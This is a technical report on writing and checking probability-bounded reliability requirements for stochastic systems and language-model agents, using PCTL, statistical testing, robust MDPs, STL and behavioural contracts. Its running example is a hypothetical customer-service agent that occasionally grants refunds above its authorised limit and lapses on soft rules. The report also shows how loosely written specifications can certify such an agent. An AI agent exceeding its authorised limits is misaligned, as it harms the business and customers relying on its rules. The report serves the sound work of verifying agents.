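# Probability-bounded reliability specifications for stochastic systems and learning agents

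## What a reliability requirement with a probability bound says

A probability-bounded reliability specification defines how often a system whose behaviour is partly random must behave acceptably, how large a deviation is still acceptable, and over what period. Engineers have long written such requirements for aircraft equipment and nuclear plants. Developers now also write them for agents built on language models, which can handle the same request well one time and badly the next.

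The engineering definition of reliability already contains all three quantities. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the "probability of performing as required" for a given time interval under given conditions. A requirement sets a minimum for that probability, which is the bound p. The time interval becomes the horizon T, the number of steps over which someone judges the system. The tolerance δ is implicit in "as required". The definition in GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* makes it explicit by requiring the equipment to work "within specified performance limits". For example, a radio that drifts slightly off frequency has not failed if the limits allow the drift.

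In *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, Adams writes that a complete reliability statement must include a probability, a function, a time and the operating conditions. For example, an aircraft navigation unit might have a 0.9991 probability of operating as required for the next ten hours of flight. An average lifetime can't replace such a statement, because products with the same average can differ in reliability. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. The one with exponentially distributed lifetimes has a 0.905 probability of surviving a ten-hour mission, while the one with normally distributed lifetimes and a standard deviation of 40 hours has a 0.988 probability. Time can also be measured in units other than hours. The natural unit for a car starter is the demand, and Electropedia's entry *reliability of an item* allows operating cycles or distance run, provided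 the writer states the unit.

NIST, the US standards institute, applies the same definition to AI systems, where its details are harder to specify. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs all three of a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. For an AI agent, the envelope covers the intended users, the inputs and the tools, and the evidence may stop being valid as soon as the model or a tool changes.

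### Runs, chains and policies

For example, a company might run a customer-service agent built on a language model, in sessions of 100 turns each. The agent has a hard rule never to grant a refund above its authorised limit. It also has soft rules, such as keeping a civil tone and citing the policy behind a decision, and a lapse in these is tolerable if the agent repairs it within a recovery window of k turns. The company requires at least 95% of sessions to contain no hard violation. In 294 of 300 recorded sessions, the agent kept the hard rule throughout, and in each of the other six it broke the rule in exactly one turn.

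A session is one complete run of the system, written as a sequence of states and actions. Here T is 100, p is 0.95, and δ for the refund rule is zero.

"No refund above the limit" is true or false of a single run. The 95% requirement is a property of the whole system, since you can't tell from one run whether a percentage is met. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, illustrate the difference with service agreements. An agreement can require a mean response time below one second in every run, or only over all runs together, which allows a few runs to be very slow.

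Turns and sessions are just as easy to confuse, and the choice between them changes the numbers a great deal. The 300 sessions contain 30,000 turns, of which six broke the refund rule, so 99.98% of turns comply but only 98% of sessions do. Requiring 95% of the turns in every session to comply would permit five oversized refunds per session. If turns were independent, an agent that complied in 95% of them would complete only about six sessions in a thousand without a violation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the share of whole tasks without a violation, which is the stricter standard. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

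Computing the probability of a clean session requires a model of how runs arise. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the next state is random and depends only on the present one. The refund rule needs only two states, *clean* and *violated*. Each turn moves a clean session to *violated* with probability q, and a violated session stays violated. A 100-turn session is therefore clean with probability $(1-q)^{100}$. With q = 0.0005, or one oversized refund per 2,000 turns, this probability is 95.1%, just above the bound. With q = 0.001, it is 90.5%.

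In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent's choice of action also affects the next state. Suppose the agent can either look up its refund limit before it replies or reply from memory, with violation probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.002 per turn, respectively. A policy is the rule it uses to choose between these actions. Always looking up the limit yields 98.0% clean sessions, always replying from memory yields 81.9%, and alternating yields 89.6%. The agent can therefore meet the requirement, but the stronger claim that it meets the requirement whatever it chooses is false.

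Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain again, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the policy depends on the past, the states of that chain are whole histories. This is usually the case for a language model, whose next reply can depend on the entire conversation, so the two-state chain is a convenient simplification of the agent.

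### Four traditions

Four research traditions write and check requirements of this kind. They start from different materials, and their verdicts differ accordingly.

Probabilistic temporal logic starts from a known model, typically a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all specified. The requirement is written as a formula, often in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), that bounds the probability that runs have some property over time. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) gives an example with a time limit: an error occurs with a probability of 0.1 within 100 seconds. An algorithm then determines whether the model satisfies the formula, and its yes-or-no answer is only as accurate as the model.

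Statistical testing requires a sample of runs, each marked as a pass or a fail, but not the transition probabilities. The company's 300 sessions are such a sample. The test produces either an estimate with an interval around it or a decision to certify or reject the system. An unlucky sample can make either one wrong, so the result should include a stated chance of error.

In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. Suppose the company knows that an agent which looks up its limit violates the rule with a probability somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.0006 per turn. The midpoint gives 96.6% clean sessions, but the requirement is judged at the worst value, which gives 94.2%. Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game between the agent and an adversary, "nature", who picks the least favourable probabilities. Solving the game yields a worst-case guarantee and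 a policy that does as well as possible against nature.

A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about other components. The refund agent's contract might guarantee clean sessions, assuming that the payment system reports the correct limit. An analyst then checks whether the agent meets its guarantee whenever the assumption holds, and whether the guarantees of all the components together imply the requirement on the whole system. Developers have recently started using contracts to specify how language-model agents must behave.

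### Six meanings of "sound"

When people call such a specification sound, they can mean at least six things: that it is definite, satisfiable, checkable, stable, composable or faithful. In practice, a specification can have some of these properties and lack others.

A definite specification is either true or false of any given system. Requirements in ordinary English are often less definite than this, and adding a probability makes them more ambiguous. When Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) extended FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into logic, in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, they had to decide where in a sentence the probability belongs. Take the rule "if a customer asks for more than the limit, the agent refuses", with a bound of 95%. If the bound covers the whole conditional, sessions in which nobody asks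 count as successes, so an agent that grants every such request still passes with 97% when customers ask in only 3% of sessions. The same agent scores 0% if the bound covers only its response to the request. Mavridou and colleagues attached the probability to the response, partly to avoid such vacuous successes.

A specification is satisfiable if some system could meet it. The refund requirement is satisfiable because an agent that grants no refunds meets it. If the specification also required one session in ten to end with a refund above the limit, no agent could satisfy both requirements. Some contradictions are harder to detect. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every PCTL formula whether some Markov chain satisfies it. The result does not apply to formulas whose truth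 depends only on a bounded initial part of each run, such as a requirement on 100-turn sessions. For these easier cases, earlier work had established a limit on the size of the model one has to look for.

A specification is checkable if someone can establish, with a stated error, whether it holds. The fixed horizon helps here too, because the company knows after turn 100 whether a session was clean, whereas observation can never confirm a promise not to overpay in an endless run. Very demanding bounds are also hard to check. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At a constant failure rate, confirming that target at 95% confidence by observation alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Testing by itself will therefore hardly ever confirm the target, even though it is definite.

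A specification is stable if small errors in the model don't change its verdict. The two-state chain passes at q = 0.0005 with 95.1% clean sessions and fails at q = 0.00052 with 94.9%, and 300 sessions are too few to tell these violation rates apart. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) describes verification results as often highly sensitive to changes in the transition probabilities. Small errors can also change whether an individual run satisfies the formula. A theorem in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) relates the stability of a satisfaction probability to how few runs lie close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. If the refund limit is 200 dollars and the agent often grants 199.90, a small error in the recorded amounts can make many clean sessions count as violations.

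Once a system has two or more agents, it matters whether its specification is composable, meaning that bounds on the parts yield a useful bound on the whole. Suppose the refund agent shares each session with a second agent, and each keeps the hard rule in 95% of sessions. Both keep it in 90% to 95% of sessions, depending on how often their failures coincide. If their failures are independent, the share is 90.25%, the product of the two rates. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the rates without evidence of independence, citing experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

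The hardest quality to secure is faithfulness, which means that the specification captures what its writers wanted. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agent reached the correct result, such as having the right dispute on file, in 69.29% of the 840 runs. It also followed the required procedure, such as telling a customer that the bank needs written confirmation, in only 13.81%. A specification that covers only the final record can be definite, satisfiable and checkable, but four in five of the runs that met it here broke procedure. Strict grading accounts for some of the gap, because even one minor failed item fails the procedure check, and a language model does part of the grading. Still, the gap is too wide for the final record to stand in for the whole requirement.

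A weakness of the refund requirement is that it counts every session, including those in which the customer didn't ask for too much. If only 12 of the 300 customers asked for too much, and all six violations came from those sessions, the agent gave in to half of them. The company's record doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't include the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, which Pan and colleagues call exposure.

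Reading the formula carefully is a weak safeguard against such mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether formal specifications would guarantee a win in a simple capture-the-flag game. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time on average, and they leaned towards approving faulty specifications. Those familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat better, but also to be overconfident. The formulas contained no probabilities, and adding them would be unlikely to make the task easier.

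Whether the method that checks a specification is sound is a separate question from whether the specification itself is adequate. For statistical methods, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) defines a procedure as sound if the interval it returns contains the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true value is. Many existing tools fail this test, often because they use textbook intervals that reach the promised level only on average. Methods that appear exact can also be unsound. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in MDPs, can return an arbitrarily wrong answer under its common stopping rule. A better procedure can fix faults like these, but it can't fix a requirement that misses its purpose. A flawless test of the 95% bound will correctly certify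 an agent that grants every excessive refund customers ask for, as long as few enough of them ask.

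## Temporal logic: stating and computing the probability of a run property

Probabilistic temporal logic gives each part of a reliability requirement a fixed place in a formula. The standard logic for Markov chains is PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. It extends CTL (computation tree logic), whose formulas can require something of every run or of at least one run. Requiring every session to stay within the limit is too strict for the refund agent, which will exceed it at some point over enough sessions. Requiring only that a clean session be possible is too weak to give any assurance. PCTL replaces "every" and "at least one" with a probability.

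### States, runs and formulas

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a given state, and a path formula is true or false of a run that starts there. Kučera (2026), in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable*, a set of lecture slides, gives the grammar in its modern form, which in slightly different notation is:

$$\varphi ::= a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid P_{\bowtie r}(\Phi)$$

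$$\Phi ::= X\varphi \mid \varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\, U^{\le k}\, \varphi_2$$

Here $a$ is a label that a state may carry, such as *breach*, $\bowtie$ is a comparison such as ≥, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. The path formulas have these meanings:

- $X\varphi$ ("next"): φ holds one step later.
- $\varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2$ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds at every step before it.
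- $\varphi_1\, U^{\le k}\, \varphi_2$ ("bounded until"): the same, but φ₂ has to arrive within k steps.

Two useful operators follow from these. "Eventually within k steps", $F^{\le k}\varphi$, is bounded until with a first argument that is always true. A soft rule with a recovery window of k turns needs this operator. "Always up to T", $G^{\le T}\varphi$, means that φ never fails within T steps, so it is the negation of $F^{\le T}\neg\varphi$.

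The refund requirement then becomes

$$P_{\ge 0.95}(G^{\le 100}\, \neg \mathit{breach}),$$

which is equivalent to $P_{\le 0.05}(F^{\le 100}\, \mathit{breach})$. The bound p and the horizon T are both visible. The tolerance δ isn't, because it sits inside the label: someone has to decide beforehand which refunds count as a breach.

The operator $P$ turns a statement about runs back into a statement about a state. The formula above is either true or false at the start of a session, even though it concerns a percentage. One probability requirement can therefore appear inside another.

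### A calculation by hand

Take a three-state model of the agent, in which each turn moves the session from one state to the next with these probabilities:

| From | to compliant | to soft violation | to hard breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| compliant | 0.9698 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| soft violation | 0.8 | 0.1998 | 0.0002 |
| hard breach | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in the earlier two-state chain, a session can't leave the breach state. Let $x_n(s)$ be the probability of avoiding a breach for the next n turns, starting from state s. With no turns left the answer is obvious: $x_0$ is 1 in the compliant and soft-violation states and 0 in the breach state. For each earlier turn, average over the possible next states:

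$$x_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, x_{n-1}(s').$$

With one turn left, the compliant state has the value 0.9698 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.0002 × 0 = 0.9998. The soft-violation state also has 0.8 + 0.1998 = 0.9998. With two turns left, both have 0.9998² ≈ 0.9996. After 100 passes, both have $0.9998^{100}$, or about 0.980. This is above 0.95, so the formula is true at the start of a session.

The soft violations do not affect this answer only because they leave the risk of a breach unchanged. If the risk after a soft violation were ten times as high, at 0.002, raising one number to the hundredth power would no longer work. The same recursion would still work, and would give 0.974 for a session that starts in the compliant state.

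For an MDP, each pass also requires choosing an action in every state. Choosing the action with the lowest value gives a lower bound that holds for every policy, and choosing the highest gives the best the agent could achieve. For the agent that either looks up its limit or replies from memory, these values are the 81.9% and 98.0% computed earlier. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) explains that verification normally takes the worst case because the analyst wants the bound to hold whichever actions are chosen.

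### Per turn or per session

Moving the probability operator changes the demand on the agent. Suppose the company raises its bound to 99%. If it means that 99% of sessions must be clean throughout, the formula is

$$P_{\ge 0.99}(G^{\le 100}\, \neg \mathit{breach}).$$

If it means that each turn of a clean session must stay clean with a probability of 99%, the formula is

$$P_{\ge 1}\big(G^{\le 99}(\neg \mathit{breach} \Rightarrow P_{\ge 0.99}(X\, \neg \mathit{breach}))\big).$$

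An agent that only just meets the per-turn version completes $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%, of its sessions without an oversized refund.

With independent turns, the conversion between the two is

$$p_{\text{session}} = p_{\text{turn}}^{\,T}, \qquad p_{\text{turn}} = p_{\text{session}}^{\,1/T}.$$

A 99% bound on 100-turn sessions therefore requires a success probability of about 0.9999 per turn, or at most one breach in 9,950 turns. For strict bounds, dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of turns is nearly as accurate, so 1% over 100 turns becomes 0.01% per turn. This per-turn limit still guarantees the session bound when turns depend on one another, because the probability of at least one breach can't exceed the sum of the per-turn breach probabilities.

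The nested formula applies in every clean state that a session can reach, so it bounds the risk of each turn whatever has happened before. The probability that a whole session is clean is therefore at least 36.6%, even if turns are not independent. A log in which 99% of turns are clean on average does not guarantee this minimum. The average is the same whether one session in a hundred is bad at every turn, which leaves 99% of sessions clean, or every session has exactly one bad turn, which leaves none clean.

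### Requirements without a time limit

Without a horizon, this model cannot satisfy the refund requirement, because the probability of never committing a breach is the limit of $0.9998^n$ as n grows, which is zero.

An unbounded formula is more useful when some other event ends the session. Suppose that in each turn the customer closes the session with probability 0.01 and the agent commits a breach with probability 0.0002. The path formula is $\neg \mathit{breach}\; U\; \mathit{closed}$. Its probability x satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.9898x, because the session closes this turn with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.9898 neither event occurs and the probability is still x at the next turn. So x = 0.01/0.0102, or 98.0%.

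A larger model has one such equation for every state. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, note that exact methods such as linear programming don't seem to scale to large systems. Most tools instead use value iteration, which repeats the recursion from the hand calculation until the values barely change. The values start at zero everywhere except in the target states and rise towards the true probabilities.

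It is hard to tell when the values have converged. The common rule is to stop once two successive passes differ by less than some threshold, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in most tools, according to Hartmanns and Kaminski. But values that are converging slowly can meet this threshold while still far from the answer.

One example is a process that succeeds with probability 0.0000005 in each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise continues. By symmetry, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. The first pass of value iteration changes the value from 0 to 0.0000005, which is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports practically zero. Measuring the change relative to the current value helps only a little, because the program then stops after about 693,000 passes and reports 0.25.

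Real tools make errors of this size. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested an MDP with just 41 states where the right answer was 0.5. The checker MRMC returned 0, and the widely used checker PRISM returned about 0.194. Hartmanns and Kaminski add that the problem has occurred in benchmarks and real case studies as well as in contrived examples, although on most models the usual rule happens to stop close enough. Because the values rise from below, stopping early underestimates the probability of reaching the target, which makes the system look safer than it is if the target is a breach.

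Haddad and Monmege's repair, interval iteration, runs a second sequence downwards from 1 alongside the one that rises from 0. The true probability always lies between them, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. For the slow process above, closing the gap to 10⁻⁶ takes about 13.8 million passes, so the first stop was far too early.

Interval iteration must also first merge any group of states within which a policy can cycle forever. Otherwise, the upper values in that group can stay at 1, because each is computed from the others. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) and Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration obtain the upper bound differently. The optimistic method guesses a bound from the result of ordinary value iteration, then tests it with further passes. If all the guessed values fall, the guess was a valid upper bound.

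Even these repairs have had faults. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. The team therefore proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and extended the proof to the executable code, including its rounding. The verified program was about as fast as existing tools.

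The 100-turn requirement escapes the stopping problem entirely. Its recursion ends after exactly 100 passes, and only rounding error remains.

### Whether any system could comply

A team often writes its requirements before it has a system to check, and would then like to know whether they are satisfiable. For CTL this is decidable, and *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) recalls the reason: every satisfiable formula has a finite model whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. PCTL has no such property. Some of its formulas have only infinite models, for example

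$$P_{>0}\big(G(\neg \mathit{breach} \wedge P_{>0}(F\, \mathit{breach}))\big).$$

This describes an agent that could commit a breach at any turn but has some chance of never doing so. In a finite chain where a breach always remains possible, the chance of one within some fixed number of steps has a positive minimum, so a breach almost surely happens eventually. In an infinite chain, the risk can shrink fast enough that a breach may never happen. If the risk is 1/4 in the first turn, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, about 58% of runs never contain a breach.

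PCTL satisfiability therefore involves two problems, whether a formula has a finite model and whether it has any model. Chodil and Kučera proved the first undecidable in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* (2024), and a journal version followed in 2026. They announced the general result in a preprint, *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024), and published it in the 2025 paper on satisfiability and validity. They deserve the credit for both results, although *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* (2015) had already claimed undecidability. The 2018 paper still listed the question as open, and so did Chodil and Kučera before giving their own proof.

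An algorithm can find a finite model of a formula whenever one exists. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it decides whether the formula has a model with at most n states by translating the question into arithmetic over the real numbers. If there is no finite model, the search never ends unless one can compute from the formula a maximum size to try. Kučera remarks that such a bound looked plausible, but the 2024 theorem rules it out.

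The proof turns simple programs called Minsky machines into formulas. A Minsky machine can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it reaches finitely many configurations. For each machine, Chodil and Kučera construct a formula whose models contain a separate state for every configuration the machine reaches. The formula has a finite model exactly when the machine reaches finitely many configurations. It always has an infinite model, so this construction can't show that the general problem, which allows infinite models, is undecidable.

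For the general problem, Chodil and Kučera construct a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a two-counter machine can return to certain instructions infinitely often. The hard part is to store a number of any size using a formula of fixed length. They store it as a pair of probabilities. Some fixed pair stands for zero, and adding one changes the pair $(v_1, v_2)$ to

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{1-v_1},\; \frac{\lambda v_2}{1-v_1}\right),$$

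where λ is a constant below 1/4. To see the geometry, take λ = 0.2 and let (0.5, 0.5) stand for zero. Then one is (0.4, 0.2) and two is roughly (0.333, 0.067).

A single probability would not be enough, because a formula can constrain only averages over the next states. If 0.4 alone stood for one, a model could satisfy the formula with a mixture of 40% states storing zero and 60% states storing two, whose average is also 0.4. With pairs, the same mixture averages (0.4, 0.24), and its second number differs from that of the pair for one. The pairs are corners of a convex region, and a corner is never an average of other points in that region. Other parts of the formula rule out points outside the region.

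The general problem is harder than the finite one because no procedure can guarantee that it will eventually confirm every satisfiable formula as satisfiable. Nor can any sound system of proof rules derive every PCTL formula that holds in all Markov chains. Chodil and Kučera show that both results hold even when the only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always", without time limits.

Satisfiability remains decidable for several restricted versions of PCTL. One allows only the thresholds 0 and 1, so a formula can require something to be certain or possible but can't require a probability of 95%. Its satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time. Another is the bounded fragment, which covers the refund requirement. The 2018 paper adds some fragments built from "eventually" and "always" under further restrictions.

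However, the 2024 undecidability result already holds for formulas that combine a condition on the first two steps with a single requirement that, with probability 1, another two-step condition holds forever. A company that adds one permanent rule to a set of short-range ones may therefore end up with a set of rules for which no tool is guaranteed to find every contradiction. A tool can still often find a particular contradiction, since undecidability rules out only a method that works for all formulas.

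Checking a given finite system is much easier, because its states and probabilities don't have to be searched for. The algorithm marks the states in which the innermost subformula is true, then works outwards, doing one numerical calculation for each probability operator. *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* notes that this takes polynomial time for Markov chains. In practice, the size of the system limits what can be checked. A chain that records whether each of the last 20 turns contained a soft violation needs about a million states, and a language model's reply can depend on far more than this record. When the chain is too large or its probabilities are unknown, analysts can sample runs instead.

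### From English to formulas

Few engineers write nested probability operators by hand, and the difference between the per-turn and per-session formulas shows how easily they could go wrong. The extension of NASA's FRET tool by Mavridou and colleagues lets them write restricted English instead. A requirement has up to seven fields, including the condition that triggers it, the component, the probability, the timing and the response. For the refund agent, one could write:

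*Whenever overLimitRequest the agent shall with probability >= 0.99 at the next timepoint satisfy refused.*

Ignoring timing details, this corresponds to $P_{\ge 1}(G(\mathit{overLimitRequest} \Rightarrow P_{\ge 0.99}(X\, \mathit{refused})))$. The tool's output language is PCTL*, an extension of PCTL in which one probability operator can cover a combination of path properties. PCTL can require that 95% of sessions are clean and that 95% end with the problem solved, but an agent can meet both requirements with only 90% of sessions doing both. In PCTL*, the company can require that 95% of sessions do both.

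The English keyword "whenever" applies the rule at every step where the condition is true, while "upon" applies it only when the condition becomes true. If a customer keeps up an excessive demand for three turns, "whenever" requires a refusal after each turn and "upon" requires one only after the first. The probability covers the response together with its deadline, because a response alone, such as "refused", is either true or false in a state and could only have probability 0 or 1.

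The tool has 560 templates, one for each permitted combination of fields, and a translation algorithm produces the formula for each. To check the formulas, Mavridou and colleagues generated random probabilistic models and wrote a separate program that computes the expected answer from the template. They then compared that answer with PRISM's result for the formula. They also proved that every generated formula is well formed.

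To evaluate the language, they collected 334 requirements from research papers, public repositories and an industrial case study on aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously. They conclude that it can express a wide range of probabilistic requirements. The collection is good evidence of coverage because the requirements came from many authors. It is weaker evidence that engineers will choose the right words, because some of the requirements had already been formalised.

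If the writer leaves out the timing, the tool assumes "eventually", which could lead to a mistake. For example, an agent that pays an excessive refund and then refuses the customer's next request would satisfy a rule meant to stop the payment.

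## Tolerated deviations and recovery deadlines

The formulas so far include the tolerance δ in the label *breach*. This works for the refund limit but less well for the soft rules, because the company can tolerate an occasional curt reply and cares more about how bad the lapse is and how soon it ends. A specification can allow for lapses by measuring their size, grading their persistence, or setting a deadline for recovery.

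### Measuring the size of a deviation

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, as in "the refund is at most 200 dollars", and its operators can carry explicit time limits. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits the logic to Maler and Nickovic (2004), and its quantitative semantics, known as robustness, to Donzé and Maler (2010). Robustness gives each run a number ρ in place of a plain verdict:

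- For a threshold, ρ is the distance to it, so a refund of x dollars has ρ = 200 − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

If the agent grants refunds of 150, 180 and 199.90 dollars in one session, the margins are 50, 20 and 0.10, so "always at most 200" has ρ = 0.10. A fourth refund of 230 dollars would lower ρ to −30. The run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* points out that a value of zero does not show whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, a refund of exactly 200 dollars has zero margin under both "at most 200", which it satisfies, and "below 200", which it violates.

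To tolerate small deviations, the company can accept any session with ρ ≥ −δ. With δ = 5 dollars, refunds of up to 205 dollars pass. STL has no probability operator, so the company must set the probability bound outside the formula, by requiring ρ ≥ −δ in at least 95% of sessions.

"Always" uses only the margin at the worst moment, so a session with one 230-dollar refund and a session with fifty of them both have ρ = −30. A single δ also works poorly when a formula mixes units, because "and" would then compare dollars with seconds. Civility has no unit, and although a language model could score it from 0 to 1, the margin would be only as meaningful as the scores.

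Some versions of STL include probabilities, and what a formula requires depends on where the probability bound is placed. In *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), each bound applies to an event at a single time step, and the temporal operators combine these bounds. An "always" formula with a 98% bound therefore applies to each turn, not to whole sessions, and can hold even if every session contains a violation.

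### Grading persistence

*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* extends PCTL to tolerate deviations without measuring them. It adapts an idea that Tabuada and Neider developed for non-probabilistic logic, which distinguishes four ways a run can fail to satisfy "always φ", some worse than others. Together with full satisfaction, these give five truth values.

| Truth value of "always φ" | What happens along the run |
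|---|---|
| 1111 | φ holds at every step |
| 0111 | φ fails only finitely often |
| 0011 | φ fails infinitely often and also holds infinitely often |
| 0001 | φ holds only finitely often |
| 0000 | φ never holds |

The grades are most useful for requirements with an assumption, such as "if the payment system always reports the correct limit, the agent always respects it". In ordinary logic, a single wrong report makes this statement true, however the agent behaves afterwards. With graded values, the statement is fully true only if the agent's violation is no worse than the payment system's. If the payment system errs finitely often, the agent may exceed the limit too, but it must eventually stop for good. The assumption and the agent's obligation can each have their own probability bound, and checking a finite Markov chain still takes polynomial time.

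The grades are too coarse for 100-turn sessions. They are defined for infinite runs, so an analyst has to extend each session, for example by repeating its last state forever. An agent that is rude for 99 turns and civil on the last then receives 0111, the same grade as an agent with one brief lapse, so a recovery deadline is needed to distinguish them.

### A deadline for recovery

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, combines a probability bound, a tolerance and a recovery window in one definition for language-model agents. At each turn t, the hard score $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ is the share of hard rules that the agent satisfies, and the soft score $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ is the share of soft rules. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of length T if it meets two conditions. The hard condition is

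$$P\big[\,C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ for all } t \le T\,\big] \ge p,$$

and the soft condition is

$$P\big[\,\text{for every } t \le T \text{ with } C_{\text{soft}}(t) < 1-\delta, \text{ some } t' \in \{t, \dots, \min(t+k, T)\} \text{ has } C_{\text{soft}}(t') \ge 1-\delta\,\big] \ge p.$$

Both probabilities apply only to sessions that start in a state satisfying the contract's preconditions. Bhardwaj suggests p ≥ 0.99 for safety-critical agents and says 0.90 may be enough for advisory ones. Here, the tolerance δ is a share of the soft rules, not a distance in dollars.

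A turn is deviant if its soft score is below 1 − δ. A session meets the soft condition exactly when it never has more than k deviant turns in a row and its last turn is not deviant.

Bhardwaj also translates the two conditions into PCTL:

$$P_{\ge p}\big(G\,(C_{\text{hard}} = 1)\big)$$

$$P_{\ge p}\big(G\,(C_{\text{soft}} < 1-\delta \Rightarrow F^{\le k}\,(C_{\text{soft}} \ge 1-\delta))\big)$$

Neither formula contains the horizon T, but both match the definition if the last state of each session repeats forever. The soft formula belongs to the larger logic PCTL* and not to PCTL, because PCTL requires a probability operator directly in front of $F^{\le k}$.

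Adding the missing operator would change the requirement. In the three-state model of the refund agent, a compliant turn leads to a soft violation with probability 0.03, and a soft violation leads back to compliance with probability 0.8. If we ignore hard breaches, the agent recovers within two turns of any lapse with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it satisfies a PCTL formula that requires a 95% chance of recovery after each lapse. But a session has nearly three lapses on average, and only 86% of sessions recover from all of them in time.

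Lengthening the window helps only up to a point. If sessions start in the compliant state and δ is zero, 54% of them meet the soft condition with k = 1, 86% with k = 2, 94% with k = 3 and 96% with k = 4. Because 3.6% of sessions end during a lapse, with no time left to recover, no window can raise the figure above 96.4%, and the agent could not meet a 97% requirement.

The tolerance can allow an agent to break the same soft rule on every turn. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, breaking one rule gives a soft score of 0.9, which meets the threshold, so an agent could never cite the refund policy and still have no deviant turns. With nine rules, the same behaviour scores 0.889 and counts as a deviation, so adding a trivial tenth rule would hide it.

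The company can close this loophole by giving each soft rule its own deadline. A non-probabilistic definition in the same paper has a recovery clause that applies to each rule separately, but another of its clauses forbids soft violations altogether.

The two conditions also have separate probabilities, so a 95% bound on each again guarantees both together in only 90% of sessions. If each bound is p, the guarantee is 2p − 1, or zero if that is negative. This is the two-event case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bound, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies to groups of agents. No better guarantee is possible without knowing how the failures overlap. To guarantee both conditions in 95% of sessions, the company can put them inside one probability operator or require 97.5% of each.

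Recovery in this definition means only that the soft score rises again. If the agent misstates the refund policy on turn 12 and answers an unrelated question correctly on turn 13, it counts as recovered, even though the customer still believes the wrong policy. One remedy is to define the rule over a state that persists, such as "the customer has received wrong information that the agent has not corrected", so that only a correction ends the violation.

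*Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes wrong turns, such as relying on stale data or skipping a confirmation, from irreversible actions, such as sending an email or disclosing private information. After a wrong turn, a monitor can block the next action and make the agent plan again. No later step can undo a disclosure, so the rule against it should be a hard constraint, even if the agent rarely breaks it.

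### Recovery that lasts

Suppose the agent is rude on every odd-numbered turn and civil on every even-numbered one. With k = 1, each lapse ends by the deadline and turn 100 is civil, so a 100-turn session passes with 50 rude replies. With k = 3, the agent could be rude on three turns out of four. In general, the soft condition permits deviation on up to k/(k + 1) of turns.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, had already proposed a specification that excludes this pattern. They write it as an STL formula. With this report's letters for the recovery window and the durability, it is

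$$R_{k,d}(\varphi) = \neg\varphi\; U_{[0,k]}\; G_{[0,d)}\,\varphi.$$

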